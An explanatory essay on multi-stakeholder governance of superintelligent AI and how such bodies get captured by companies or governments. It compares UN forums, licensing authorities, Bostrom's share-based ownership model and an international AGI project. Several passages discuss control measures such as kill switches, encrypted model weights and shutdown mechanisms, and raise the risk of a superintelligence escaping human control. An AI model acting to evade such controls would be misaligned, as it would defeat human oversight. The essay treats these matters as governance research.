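# Multi-stakeholder governance of superintelligent AI and how to keep it from being captured

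## What multi-stakeholder governance is and what it would mean for it to be captured

In multi-stakeholder governance, several kinds of party, such as companies, governments, civil society, experts and the public, share rule-making or oversight. Each kind that holds seats or votes is called a stakeholder group. This mix distinguishes the arrangement from a trade association, which includes only companies, and an intergovernmental organisation, which includes only governments. Many people now propose multi-stakeholder governance for superintelligent AI. The usual objection is that such a body will end up serving its richest or most powerful member, which political scientists and economists call capture.

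A democracy has a law defining who may vote, but there is no agreed test of who counts as a stakeholder or who may speak for a stakeholder group. Whoever draws up the list of stakeholders therefore has a good deal of power before the first meeting. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments recognised nine "major groups", including women, farmers, trade unions and business. The International Labour Organization has included only governments, employers and workers since 1919.

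### Where the idea came from

During the 1990s, environmental groups, unions and companies began writing standards together in fields where governments had failed to agree on rules. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests, was founded in 1993, and similar schemes for fisheries and factory labour followed within the decade. Companies joined voluntarily and could leave. The schemes have had mixed results.

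The best-known definition of multi-stakeholder governance comes from internet policy. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in December 2003, governments could not agree on who should run the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group to study the question. The 2005 report of the 40-member Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) defined internet governance as what governments, companies and civil society do, "in their respective roles", to draw up and apply common principles, rules, procedures and programmes that affect how the internet develops and how people use it. The summit adopted that wording when it met again in Tunis in November 2005. The phrase "in their respective roles" matters politically because the Tunis text makes policy authority the sovereign right of states and grants companies and civil society only "an important role".

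According to an account published by Tudor Rose, the working group succeeded because its members talked with one another, held open consultations at every meeting, and only had to set out options, not negotiate a compromise. The group had no power to give orders, and neither does the Internet Governance Forum, which the Tunis summit created to discuss, advise and, where appropriate, make recommendations.

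The US government, not the forum, controlled changes to the root zone file, the internet's central directory, which tells computers where to find domains such as .com. In mid-2005 it announced that it meant to keep that authority. The working group offered four models for oversight, but the Tunis summit agreed on none of them, and the US gave up its role only in 2016. The internet is therefore a weaker precedent than its admirers suggest, because it shows only that governments, companies and campaigners can talk productively in a forum that nobody had much reason to capture.

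### The case for sharing decisions

The strongest argument for sharing decisions about AI is that no single party knows enough. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, knows how it trained a model and what its tests found. Governments have intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI. Nurses and their unions see what happens when a hospital starts to rely on it. If any one of them wrote the rules alone, they would miss things the others could have pointed out.

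Another argument, based on consent, is that people who will bear the risks of a technology have a claim to a say in how it develops, whether or not they know anything about it. The World Summit on the Information Society took this view of the internet when it based the legitimacy of governance on "the full participation of all stakeholders", from both developed and developing countries.

Supporters also argue that joint decisions are easier to carry out, because people who helped write a rule have less reason to resist it. Brazil's internet bill of rights, the Marco Civil, partly supports this. The justice ministry opened a public consultation in 2009, first on principles and then on each article of a draft. The bill reached Congress in August 2011 and stalled. It moved again only in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, and became law in 2014. The consultation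 had produced a text that many groups could accept, but this was not enough to get it through Congress, because agreement among stakeholder groups does little to persuade people who took no part in it.

Some defenders argue that shared governance protects against capture because each group can watch the others. The Transnational Institute, a research organisation in Amsterdam, argued the opposite in 2019, because nobody elected the stakeholders and a multinational and a community group do not meet as equals. Both points can be true, since a seat lets a group object, but the group's money and expertise largely determine how effectively it can do so.

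### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the term was already established when President Trump adopted it as a new name for AI in general. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. That definition, roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, includes email spam filters.

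Both meanings are now in use. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning one particular type of AI. Read with the administration's definition, the proposal would seem to ban even spam filters. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

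If a charter gives a body authority over "super intelligence" without defining the term, that authority might cover most modern software, or only systems more capable than any yet built. A developer's lawyers will argue for whichever reading suits their client. The charter needs its own definition, preferably one based on what a system can do.

### Why this is harder than governing the internet

The Tunis summit credited the internet's success to private companies that ran it day to day, "with innovation and value creation at the edges". Thousands of separate networks made up the internet, and anyone could attach a new service to them. Frontier AI is concentrated in a small number of companies that train the most capable models in very expensive data centres, and both the value and the danger originate there. A governance body can do without any one of a thousand network operators, but if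 a stakeholder group consists of five developers, each can make a serious threat to leave, because the body cannot oversee a model whose maker has left.

The speed of AI development makes this worse. The internet summits took two years to get from a failed negotiation to a working definition, and the forum they created meets once a year. Developers can release several new models in that time, so a body on the same timetable would often rule on models that developers had already replaced.

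Mistakes may also be permanent. A government can repeal a bad rule about domain names, but if a superintelligent system escaped human control, or a government used one to make itself impossible to remove, there might be nobody left who could undo it. This makes even temporary capture more dangerous. When an ordinary regulator is captured for a few years, it does harm, but a scandal or an election can end the capture. A body overseeing superintelligence might have to make its most important decision while it is captured.

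Regulators have always known less than the companies they regulate, but the companies' own engineers have generally understood the product. With superintelligence, the engineers may not. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a warning quoted by Giella that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. A developer may gain from talking up the power of its technology, but this warning does come from someone whose company is trying to build such systems. If even the engineers did not understand a system, overseers would depend on developers, or on AI systems themselves, for information about what they were overseeing.

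### Influence, agreement and capture

A party captures a public-interest body by steadily turning the body's decisions towards the party's own interests. The party is often a company, but it can also be a ministry, a foundation or a campaign group.

"Steady" matters because any party wins sometimes, and "through that party's own efforts" matters because a body can agree with a company for good reasons. Suppose a body plans to require 90 days of safety testing before each release. A developer submits evidence that the tests take 30 days, an independent evaluator confirms this at the body's request, and the body shortens the period. This is ordinary influence, which is what the developer's seat is for. If the body's own staff had reached the figure of 30 days before the developer submitted its evidence, the result would be honest agreement. But suppose the body accepts the developer's figure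 without checking it, then does the same for the next two rules, because its members rely on the developer for their data or hope to work there. The body is then on the way to capture, even if 30 days is correct.

A case from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a government has been captured. On the day of the renaming order, the White House also announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. According to Stanciuc, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and a senior OpenAI executive signed the order alongside the president, and the only consultation on the new name was a poll on the president's social media account. But an elected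 government stated its preference openly, and voters can punish it for that. Calling this capture would require evidence that the companies' efforts had repeatedly moved the administration away from what it would otherwise have decided.

### Why a small group with a lot at stake tends to win

The usual explanation of capture comes from two economists. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups whose members each have a small stake organise badly, while small groups whose members each have a large stake organise well. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971 and concluded that regulation is, in general, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

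Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $2 billion a year and be worth $50 a year to each of 300 million people. Its benefits of $15 billion a year would exceed its costs of $10 billion, so it ought to pass. But if each developer spent 1% of its stake, or $20 million, fighting the rule, they would spend $100 million in total. To match that, ten million members of the public would have to give $10 each.

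Members of the public probably won't contribute. As a crude model, if $100 million is enough to decide the matter and each contribution buys a proportional share of the result, a developer's $20 million buys a fifth of a decision worth $2 billion to it, a return of $400 million. One person's $10 buys a ten-millionth of a decision worth $50 to that person, a return of $0.000005. People who give nothing also get the same benefit if the rule passes. The public can therefore lose without bribery, and without anyone being lazy or stupid.

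The need for expertise also makes capture more likely. Dickinson cites legal scholarship finding that agencies lack the knowledge and resources to regulate new technologies fully, so they turn to industry experts for guidance. Even sincere experts will tend to see the problem as their employers do.

The theory describes a tendency, and it has exceptions. For four decades the US agency that licensed airlines let no new company into the main long-distance routes, much as Stigler would predict. But in 1978 Congress deregulated the industry over the objections of most large carriers. Concentrated interests can lose when they disagree among themselves, or when a politician expects to win votes by taking the public's side.

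Dickinson draws a more radical conclusion from the risk of capture, that legislators should mostly avoid writing new rules for AI and let courts apply general law on matters such as fraud and negligence. That would give developers fewer rules to bend, but it would also let developers, the concentrated interest in question, decide what to build. Courts also mostly award damages after harm has occurred, which is poor protection against irreversible harm.

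### Three different threats

People who warn that money or power will corrupt AI governance usually mean one of three things, each with a different remedy. For example, a body might be about to vote on delaying a model's release by six months.

The most familiar problem is that decision-makers can enrich themselves. A member who owns $2 million of the developer's shares, or expects a job there, has a private reason to vote against the delay. This is a conflict of interest, and rules on shareholdings and later employment can reduce it considerably.

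Companies would still face commercial pressure even if every member of the body were honest. The developer and its investors fear that a rival will take its customers during those six months. Executives who privately favour the delay may lobby against it anyway, or agree to it and then find a reason to release early. Banning members from holding shares would not relieve this pressure, because it falls on the company. A rule that also binds the rival might help, as might a change in what the company owes its investors.

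Domination by a government or small group is different from capture. Suppose the body votes to delay a model's release, but the head of government orders the release anyway, or the few people who control the model go ahead with it. The vote was honest but had no effect. This is called concentration of power, which means that one company, government or small group can act without needing the consent of others. A dominant party doesn't need to capture the body, though it may do so for the sake of appearances.

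The threats can reinforce one another. A company that gives in to commercial pressure and wins the race may gain enough power to ignore the governance body, and a government that wants control can buy members as easily as a company can.

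## Deciding what the body may do

How much a party will spend on capturing a body depends on what the body can decide. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $5 billion. If the body can order the delay, and lobbying would cut the chance of that by ten percentage points, the developer can spend up to $500 million on lobbying and still come out ahead. If the body can only publish a summary of its discussions, lobbying might take a tenth of a percentage point off the chance that some government later orders a delay, which is worth $5 million to the developer. A designer who gives a body more power therefore has to give it more protection from capture at the same time.

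A body can discuss AI, advise on it, set standards for it, license and inspect the companies that develop it, or own the development itself. International bodies on AI have so far mostly discussed and advised. None of the proposals that would give a body real control over superintelligence has been put into practice.

### Discussion

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counts over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

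The Dialogue can be this open because nobody can lose much there. Participants do not negotiate, and each session ends with a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs. The UN argues that this lets every country take part on an equal footing, and the written submissions give that some support. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the 1,532 submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group.

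A party that wanted to steer the Dialogue would do best to influence whoever drafts the summary. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Yet the co-chairs listed respect for human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence". They may have sensed agreement in the room that was absent from the prepared statements, but a negotiator who later reads only the summary will think governments agreed more than they did.

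Paying for people to attend is another way to gain influence. The UN publishes the names of donors who support participants from developing countries. For Geneva, the donors were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry, none of which develops AI.

Companies have a more direct role in the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched around the time of the Geneva meeting. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that its more than 40 founding members include people from Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Cohere. At their first meeting, the members asked for action to build trust in AI, widen access to it and put it to practical use. Wider access and more uses also mean more customers, so the companies can sincerely support most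 of this agenda without giving up much. An agency that promotes useful technology would probably have chosen the same subjects anyway, so this isn't capture. A better test for capture would be whether the commission ever recommends something its corporate members oppose.

So far, companies' indifference has hurt the UN more than their attempts to control it. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped establish the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies ask governments to act together on safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow AI development.

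Pressure for something stronger is growing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. On 23 November, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres warned there that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to that one-year deadline.

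The summit also dealt with control of the most capable models. Finland's minister said it had heeded a call on the subject from the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. These aims could conflict, for example if one developer supplied most of a region's chips and governments there hesitated to support an inspection that the developer opposed.

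### Advice and standards

An advisory body can recommend one option over the others, which a forum usually can't. Governments create such bodies readily because they can do so without a treaty and can ignore the advice. The UN's scientific panel on AI advises the Dialogue in this way. Whoever picks the advisers or frames their question has most of the influence, and outsiders rarely notice because the result looks like expert opinion.

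Publishing contributors' names helps readers see what part companies played in a document. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which recommends a framework centred on the UN, names people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE among its contributors. It separately lists the writing group, who came from Chinese research institutes and the conference's own staff. The lists show that companies commented but, at least formally, did not write the text. They don't show whose comments changed it, which an advisory body on superintelligence should also publish.

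Standards go further because they specify what a promise requires. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the ITU, has argued that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements, as Stokel-Walker reports. A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities means little until somebody decides which tests to run, how many times, and what counts as failing.

These details are where a well-staffed company can gain most. For example, a standard might pass a model if it gives dangerous help in no more than 1% of test attempts. A model whose true rate is 2% should fail, but it will pass by luck about 40% of the time if testers make 100 attempts, compared with about 1% of the time if they make 1,000. A developer could argue for the shorter test because it is cheaper, in a technical meeting that no journalist attends, and the published limit would still be 1%.

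A voluntary standard can also gain force after it is written. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, writes voluntary food standards. Since 1995, World Trade Organization rules have treated those standards as the benchmark for food safety, so a country that wants a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically. Companies had helped write standards that now carried weight in trade disputes. A standards body should therefore have strict conflict-of-interest rules from the start, even while its standards are voluntary.

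### Licensing and inspection

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the company, proposed an international authority over any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then require it. Below the threshold, developers would need no licences or audits of this kind.

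The proposed authority would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but could also restrict deployment. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license reactors. The authority would have some of a national regulator's power, so it could prevent harm instead of only reporting it, and developers would have to show it their work.

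Critics saw licensing as a way for leading companies to protect themselves from competition. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. The complaint has some force, because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If complying with an inspection regime costs $100 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.5% of it, and one with revenue of $500 million spends 20%. A government could even use licensing to create a monopoly deliberately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that the US could outlaw unlicensed projects and license only one approved company if it decided that competition had become too dangerous.

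OpenAI's exemption for smaller systems answers part of the criticism, but it gives companies a reason to fight over where the threshold is set. Suppose the leading developer trains its models with 20 units of computing power and its nearest rival uses 5. A threshold of 10 would burden only the leader, while a threshold of 4 would burden both and cost the rival a larger share of its revenue. Each company can find a safety argument for the number it prefers. The threshold also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 20 units today will need 5 in two years and fall below a threshold of 10.

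Inspection still seems justified despite the risk of entrenchment, but licences would need careful design. The authority could charge fees in proportion to revenue, license every applicant that passes the same published tests, and let its own technical staff propose changes to the threshold. Someone would still need to oversee the authority. OpenAI called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism.

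The company's more recent commitments are weaker than its 2023 proposal. In September 2026 Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman and the other executives who agreed did not help work out the details. OpenAI also signed the Paris Call in November, promising shutdown mechanisms, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth. Neither step would create an authority that could refuse a developer permission.

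### Open global investment

A body that owns AI development does not have to wait for a company to submit a model. It can decide what to build and how fast, and it sees test results as they come in. But it also has a reason to want the model released, and anyone who captures it gains control of both the technology and the rules.

Under Bostrom's model, private companies would keep developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and investors around the world could own shares in them. AGI means AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, and the model is meant for the period before full superintelligence. It can include several companies, but the most detailed example has one, based in the US and listed on the stock market. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments could all buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.

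All shares would earn profits, but different classes would carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while the company might reserve the other classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allocate class C to founders and other key parties. If the company issued 900,000 class A shares, 99,000 class B shares and 1,000 class C shares, all earning the same profit per share, class C holders would receive 0.1% of the profit and have 34.6% of the votes. Class A holders would receive 90% of the profit and have 31.1% of the votes.

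The company could stop its own work, and the host government could block a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Such promises are easy to break, so Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries and giving a group of governments cryptographic keys. With nine governments, for example, the data centres might run only while at least four kept signalling approval, so at least six would have to withhold it to shut them down.

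The main objection is that richer people would have more influence. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and most people in poor countries could afford few shares or none. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse, since a project owned by the US government would exclude 95.8% of humanity. The paper compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If the remaining 4.2% of people share the project equally, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's company shares, which is slightly more equal. Governments and charities could also buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

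This comparison works better for profits than for control, because it ignores the extra votes in classes B and C. Fund managers would also cast many of the votes. Bostrom says three of them control about a quarter of the votes in the largest US companies. An American with no savings could help elect the government that ran a national project, but would have no vote in the company.

A harder problem for preventing capture is that Bostrom's model relies on conflicts of interest. He wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will resist attempts to seize the company. Some of the same people might have to decide whether to halt an unsafe AI model, which would cost them money. Bostrom hopes that the company and the government will each hold something like a veto over the other, but the government's veto is weaker if its officials are shareholders. Banning regulators and senior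 politicians from owning shares would solve much of this, but it would also remove some of the political protection that his model needs.

### An international project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that governments own the project directly. Forethought published it as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The plan draws on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and in which countries' votes were broadly proportional to their investment.

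The project would have nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing developers to train models with perhaps three or ten times the resources anyone would otherwise have used. A large lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

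The US would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10%, whether or not they joined. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. All owners would share in the returns, but only countries would vote.

The US could win an ordinary vote by itself. A major decision, such as deploying a model or changing the values its developers try to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The US and the other eight founders together would have 67% of the votes, barely enough to pass one. Any four founders could block a major decision, and the US could block one alone.

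The charter would have to say how to count shares that carry no vote. Forethought intends the US to have 52% of the votes. But if companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only countries' shares, the US would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and only the requirement for six founders would restrain it. Selling shares to private investors would thus have increased American control, though it might seem to spread ownership.

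To stop the US from taking over, the project would put half of its data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the engineering proves possible, it would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and divide them among the founders. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights.

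The strongest objection is that a monopoly on AGI could produce the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. One country would make most decisions, and most of the world would have little say. Forethought concedes that the group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust" and is not confident that the project would be better than well-regulated private development. It replies that the US would probably dominate anyway, and that allies could restrain the US more if they had votes and kill switches.

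That reply is reasonable only if the restraints keep working once AGI exists. Bostrom recounts that the US dominated Intelsat at first and other countries gradually gained power. A lead in satellites could not make American control permanent, but a lead in AGI might. The proposal therefore depends heavily on kill switches and encryption that nobody has tested against a determined host government. The hired developers would be another weak point, because they would understand the models better than the governments' representatives on the board.

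### Seven kinds of expertise

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, begin with who should take part. They argue that governments and companies give too much weight to technical expertise, and that other kinds of knowledge cannot be reduced to it. Their framework includes seven:

- technical practitioners, who know what systems can do
- academic researchers, who can take a longer view
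- democratic representatives, who bring electoral legitimacy
- civil society organisations, which argue for the public interest
- industry, which knows the costs of carrying out a rule
- affected communities, which have experienced the harms
- international partners, who can coordinate across borders

The groups' power would rise with the risk. For low-risk uses of AI, they would give their views in hearings and public comment periods. For medium-risk uses, citizen panels and workshops would deliberate in a more structured way. For high-risk uses, the groups would share binding authority, including vetoes and a right of appeal. The arrangement would begin with two years of trials in cities. Over the next two years, committees would gain power to order design changes or shut systems down in high-risk cases. The arrangement would extend to medium-risk uses in years five and six and be revised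 continuously after that.

Matching power to risk is sensible, because groups with little money can save their effort for decisions that matter. But the framework leaves most of the design open. Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not say how many seats each group gets, and they acknowledge that they have no clear method for identifying community representatives or establishing their legitimacy. They also warn that deliberation may cost more than organisations can afford, but do not say who would pay. If developers paid, the groups meant to balance their power would depend on them for funding. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also admit that the framework has limited means of compelling powerful companies or governments to comply.

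Giving every group a veto can block sound proposals. If seven groups decided independently and each approved sound proposals 90% of the time, all seven would approve a given one only 48% of the time. Whether deadlock makes people safer depends on what happens by default. A single veto keeps a new model off the market if developers need every group's approval to release it, but it also lets industry block restrictions on a model already in use if those require every group's approval.

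### A superintelligence as governor

Some of these weaknesses come from human limits, such as slowness and a shortage of expertise, which might be a reason to give part of the job to an AI system. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) analyses what would happen if a superintelligence held a limited governing role. The paper generously assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job, and that the job covers one field, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. It also assumes that human institutions run everything else, can suspend or dissolve the role, and must periodically renew it.

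Rost assesses the arrangement on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the system, whether they can effectively contest its decisions, whether its authority stays limited, and whether other institutions could cope if it failed. Rost finds structural failures in four of them. Better design might deal with two of these problems, the pressure to keep expanding the system's authority and the danger that its failure would spread. The other two are harder, and Rost thinks they need new political theory. Citizens could not judge reasons that no human mind could follow, and they would live under a power they could not effectively contest, even if it never mistreated them.

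Accountability would also suffer. Legislators overseeing a central bank may not follow every argument about interest rates, but they can see whether inflation met its target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all of these checks would depend on whether humans could judge its performance, so they would weaken together.

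The analysis is theoretical and considers only one system, and Rost allows that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another. Still, the analysis suggests a limit that a designer could apply to less capable AI now. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that estimated offenders' risk of committing another crime, but did not let the program determine the sentence. A governance body could use AI advice on the same terms, provided its members could still reach a conclusion without it. If they lost that ability, whoever had trained the adviser might influence every decision without holding a seat on the body.

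### Comparing the proposals

The ratings below are judgements about how exposed each proposal is to private gain by decision-makers, commercial pressure on companies, and domination by a government or small group. They assume only the safeguards that each proposal's designers included.

| Proposal | Power | Membership | Funder | Private gain | Commercial pressure | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
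| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses | All UN member states, with companies, civil society and researchers | UN agencies run it; donors support some participants | Low: it decides nothing | Low: it cannot delay a release | High: it cannot restrain anyone |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Discusses and makes recommendations | More than 40 founding members, including company figures | Not specified; the ITU launched it | Medium: some members work for interested companies | Medium: its agenda suits companies that want more customers | High: it cannot restrain anyone |
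| Framework requested at Bridgetown | Independent oversight, with powers still undecided | Countries | Undecided | Depends on who the overseers are | Depends on whether its rules bind every developer | High unless the most powerful countries join |
| Inspecting authority (2023) | Inspects, audits and restricts deployment | Not specified | Not specified | High: inspectors may want jobs in the industry | High: licences can keep rivals out | Medium: a powerful state could refuse inspection |
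| Open global investment | Owns development, under a host government's rules | Shareholders | Investors | High: officials may own shares | High: the company seeks profit | High: the host could break its promises, and a few shareholders could hold most votes |
| International AGI project | Owns development and hires developers | Nine founding countries, with others able to join | Member governments and private investors | Medium: officials may later work for the contractors | Medium: there is less of a race, but contractors want further work | High: the US has 52% of the votes |
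| Seven kinds of expertise | Ranges from consultation to binding vetoes | Seven groups | Not specified | Medium: poorer groups may accept developers' money | High: industry could veto restrictions | High: enforcement against powerful states and companies is weak |
| Superintelligence as governor | Makes binding decisions in one field | One AI system, which humans can override | Not specified | Medium: its makers could build in a bias | High if a commercial developer trains it | High: people could not effectively contest its decisions |

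## Finding where industry influence enters

By the time a governance body votes on a rule, a company may already have helped choose the subject, paid for some of the research, supplied the data and commented on the draft. The body's designers therefore need to know every point at which companies can exert influence, and roughly how much they do so at each one.

### How researchers have counted the routes

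For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the US. They showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (which includes lobbying) in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management (a company's choices about what to release or withhold) in 9. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important.

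The counts show how many interviewees thought a route mattered, not how much it changed any policy. Experts can only report what they have noticed, and the table may have prompted some answers. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before governments had begun enforcing rules on such systems, so they reveal little about enforcement. Most interviewees did not think US policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had.

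Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage of AI. They identified 27 patterns of industry influence in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles (such as officials owning shares in companies they regulate), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 articles. Reuters published 75 of the articles around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

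The most common patterns involved influencing debate and evading the law. Companies evaded the law by ignoring competition, privacy, copyright or labour laws, or by interpreting them in contentious ways. Almost half the articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from their own collection but only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people coded each article separately. At first, they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed these differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one coder saw economic coercion of a government in a partnership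 between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company, and the other did not.

Many of the 249 instances would not be capture as defined here. A company that breaks a privacy law has not changed a regulator's decisions, and an executive who says that regulation stifles innovation is taking part in ordinary public debate. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Comparing the two studies is more useful. Experts ranked advocacy second, yet lobbying hardly appeared in the Reuters sample. This is probably because private meetings seldom make news, so a body that relies on journalists to expose lobbying will miss a lot of it.

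### Before there is a draft

Suppose a rule that a developer opposes has a 60% chance of passing if it comes to a vote. Lobbying the members might cut that to 50%. Keeping the rule off the agenda cuts it to zero, six times the reduction, and members avoid having to cast an embarrassing vote.

Companies can usually shape a body's agenda without asking it to drop a subject. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which risks matter, and warning that regulation would let China win an AI race. One researcher said that developers talk so much about generating text and images that military and police uses of AI escape attention. Developers also publish their own safety policies, which can become the starting point for regulation. A company can also offer a complete draft bill, as Anthropic did with one that Politico published in October 2026.

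None of this is improper, and a company's own safety policy may be a good place to start. But people outside industry find it harder to get attention. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in The New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. A body can make influence over its agenda easier to see by recording who proposed each item, which proposals it dropped and why.

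Research funding works more slowly. Universities often cannot afford the computing power to study large models, so academics collaborate with companies that can, and tend to study questions useful to those companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Suppose 50 researchers think 30 days of safety testing is enough, 50 think it should be 90 days, and each publishes one paper a year. If company money lets the first group publish twice as much, two-thirds of the papers will favour 30 days. Every author is sincere, and disclosing each paper's funding would not reveal the papers the second group could have published with the same support.

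Industry funding does not prevent all criticism. Birhane and colleagues note that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the two that published these studies of capture. Their own laboratory is funded by foundations, so it depends on them instead of on developers. A body should therefore look at who funds a field as well as who funded each paper.

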